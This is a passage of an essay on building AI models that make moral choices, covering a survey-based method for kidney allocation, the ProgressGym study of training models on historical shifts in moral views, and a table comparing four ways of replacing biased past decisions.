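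Their test case is kidney transplants. A surgeon told them about waking at 3 a.m. to news that a donor had died and having a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. Algorithms already help in kidney exchanges, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible swap donors. One reason to let a computer handle part of the moral choice, according to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), is that people can hardly separate that choice from a matching problem too complex for them to solve.

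The proposed method has five stages.

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney.
2. Remove duplicates, add features that ethicists consider relevant, and check the list with new respondents.
3. Show people pairs of patients whose features conflict and ask who should get the kidney, with the option of flipping a coin.
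4. Fit a model to each person's choices.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

The first four stages only reproduce what people think. In an early version, the team learned weights from the choices of nearly 300 Mechanical Turk respondents, according to The Outline's *Should AI Decide Who Gets a Kidney?* Like the respondents, the resulting algorithm favoured young occasional drinkers who had never had cancer, and it left older, sicker patients waiting. More recent work on the same test case includes *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney decisions, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which covers indecision as well as moral values.

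The fifth stage makes the model more than a survey by correcting for respondents' ignorance. It borrows from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers give people different amounts of information and measure the effect on their answers. Suppose 70% of respondents prefer a light drinker to a heavy drinker. A second group, chosen at random, first learns that the heavy drinker's kidney disease is hereditary, and only 55% of them prefer the light drinker. The corrected model would predict 55% for the first group too.

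Researchers correct for confusion by varying how much information people have to take in. If someone gives a feature great weight when each patient has nine features listed, but not when each has three, the extra weight may come from overload. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it can be hard to tell overload apart from a reasonable response to context. Researchers correct for bias by leaving features such as race out of the model. Since a postcode can stand in for race, they also compare the chances of Black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if the chances differ. This is conditional demographic parity in another setting.

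The survey respondents mostly decide what counts as a bias. The vast majority thought that a patient's wealth, politics, religion, race, gender, sexual orientation or use of government assistance should make no difference. Most thought that smoking and alcohol abuse should count. Respondents were more divided about mental health, criminal records and the number of dependants. The researchers also have some influence, because they choose whom to survey and edit the list.

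Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg defend this because it helps people apply their own standards instead of imposing someone else's. That is an advantage where people's principles are better than their habits. Few members of the grant panel would say that living in district B is a reason to refuse someone, so the method would probably remove district from the model. But where most people openly think that a minority deserves less, as with the anti-Roma prejudice that Talat and colleagues describe, the survey would list belonging to that minority as a relevant feature. The method therefore still uses a fact about people as its norm, but that fact is now what they say should count instead of how they decide. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do mention that builders could exclude features on other grounds, which they would have to do to keep such a prejudice out of the model.

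In 2021 the method was a proposal, and not every correction had been tested. Researchers can check some of the corrections by giving people the missing facts and asking them again. They can't check the final prediction against an ideal observer, because no such observer exists.

The surgeon's reaction wouldn't show whether the model had correctly predicted what he would ideally think, either. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the model to prompt him to reflect when its prediction differs from his judgment, but if he then accepts the prediction, he may just be going along with it. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants answered 14 questions and received an assessment of their morality that supposedly came from an AI but was random. They then chose between 20 pairs of potential kidney recipients. Those who had read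 that they would care more about life expectancy favoured patients with a higher life expectancy.

### Training on moral change

People can be informed, calm and unbiased by their own standards and still share the moral mistakes of their time. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that models trained on current preferences will reinforce such mistakes in the people who use them. They propose that models learn from how moral views have changed, as with the abolition of slavery.

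They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train two versions of the language model Llama 3 for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. They summarize each model's answers to 5,104 questions about morality and world view as a list of 19 numbers, and compare two models' values by measuring how similar their lists are. They then give a new model three tasks.

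- **Follow:** it receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match that century's values.
- **Predict:** it receives the same information but scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** the stand-ins for people also learn from the model's answers, which creates a feedback loop. The score depends on how close the stand-ins come to the values of later centuries.

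The simplest strategy is to retrain the model on each century's preferences. Extrapolation instead predicts future preferences from past changes and trains the model on the prediction. The table gives the best scores achieved with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Higher scores are better, but they can be compared only within a column.

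| Strategy | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Retraining on current preferences did best even at predicting later ones. Second-order extrapolation did best only when the model could influence people. With another common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the order on the prediction task reversed, and second-order extrapolation scored 29.49 to retraining's 23.25. The training method therefore mattered at least as much as the strategy. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

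The stand-ins are also weak. Qiu and colleagues report that these models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and nearly all the texts are in English. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before its historical training, so the thirteenth-century model may still reflect some twenty-first-century views.

Better stand-ins would not solve a more basic problem. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because it assumes nothing in advance about the direction of moral progress. But scores on Predict and Coevolve rise as values approach those of later centuries, whatever those later values are. If slavery had returned in the twentieth century, a model that anticipated this would have scored higher. Anyone who uses such a model as a guide needs the bridge premise that people ought to do now what later people will approve of. The accomplished-fact objection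 applies to this premise too, although the premise turns future outcomes into norms rather than existing ones.

Suppose the grant panel's approval rate in district B was 50% two years ago, 45% last year and 40% this year. A straight-line projection gives 35% for next year. A charity that trained its model on that projection would be harsher to B than one that copied the panel.

A defender could reply that moral views tend to improve because people notice injustices and argue about them, so later views are some evidence of what is right. But a trend in old texts doesn't show whether views changed because of good arguments or because of conquest or propaganda. Qiu and colleagues mention another approach, in which AI systems would help with moral philosophy directly. They suggest that this could explain where new moral concepts come from, which projecting existing concepts can't do.

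### What replaces the past decision

The four methods would treat the grant panel's files very differently.

| Method | What replaces the past decision | What users must accept | Result for the grant panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | Nothing justifies the gap between districts | The same approval rate in A and B |
| Expert consistency | Near-unanimous decisions, and outcomes elsewhere | Experts who agree are right, and the outcome is worth pursuing | The model learns who kept their home |
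| Idealised judgment | What people would decide if informed and unbiased | The standards people profess are sound | District drops out if the panel agrees that it shouldn't count |
| Extrapolation | The direction in which views are moving | Later views are better | Approvals in B rise or fall with the trend |

Demographic parity addresses the panel's bias most directly, because its standard doesn't come from anyone's decisions or opinions. It works much less well in the case of the American doctors who, around 1960, thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. If they hid it equally often from every group, their decisions would satisfy demographic parity.

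The expert-consistency method would have copied the doctors wherever at least 95% of them agreed. Extrapolation would have needed signs of a change that had barely begun. Idealised judgment might have revealed the mistake, but only if the mistake came from a false belief about the facts. A survey of patients could have changed the minds of doctors who thought that patients didn't want to know, but it wouldn't have changed the minds of those who already knew that patients wanted the truth and thought it right to withhold it anyway.
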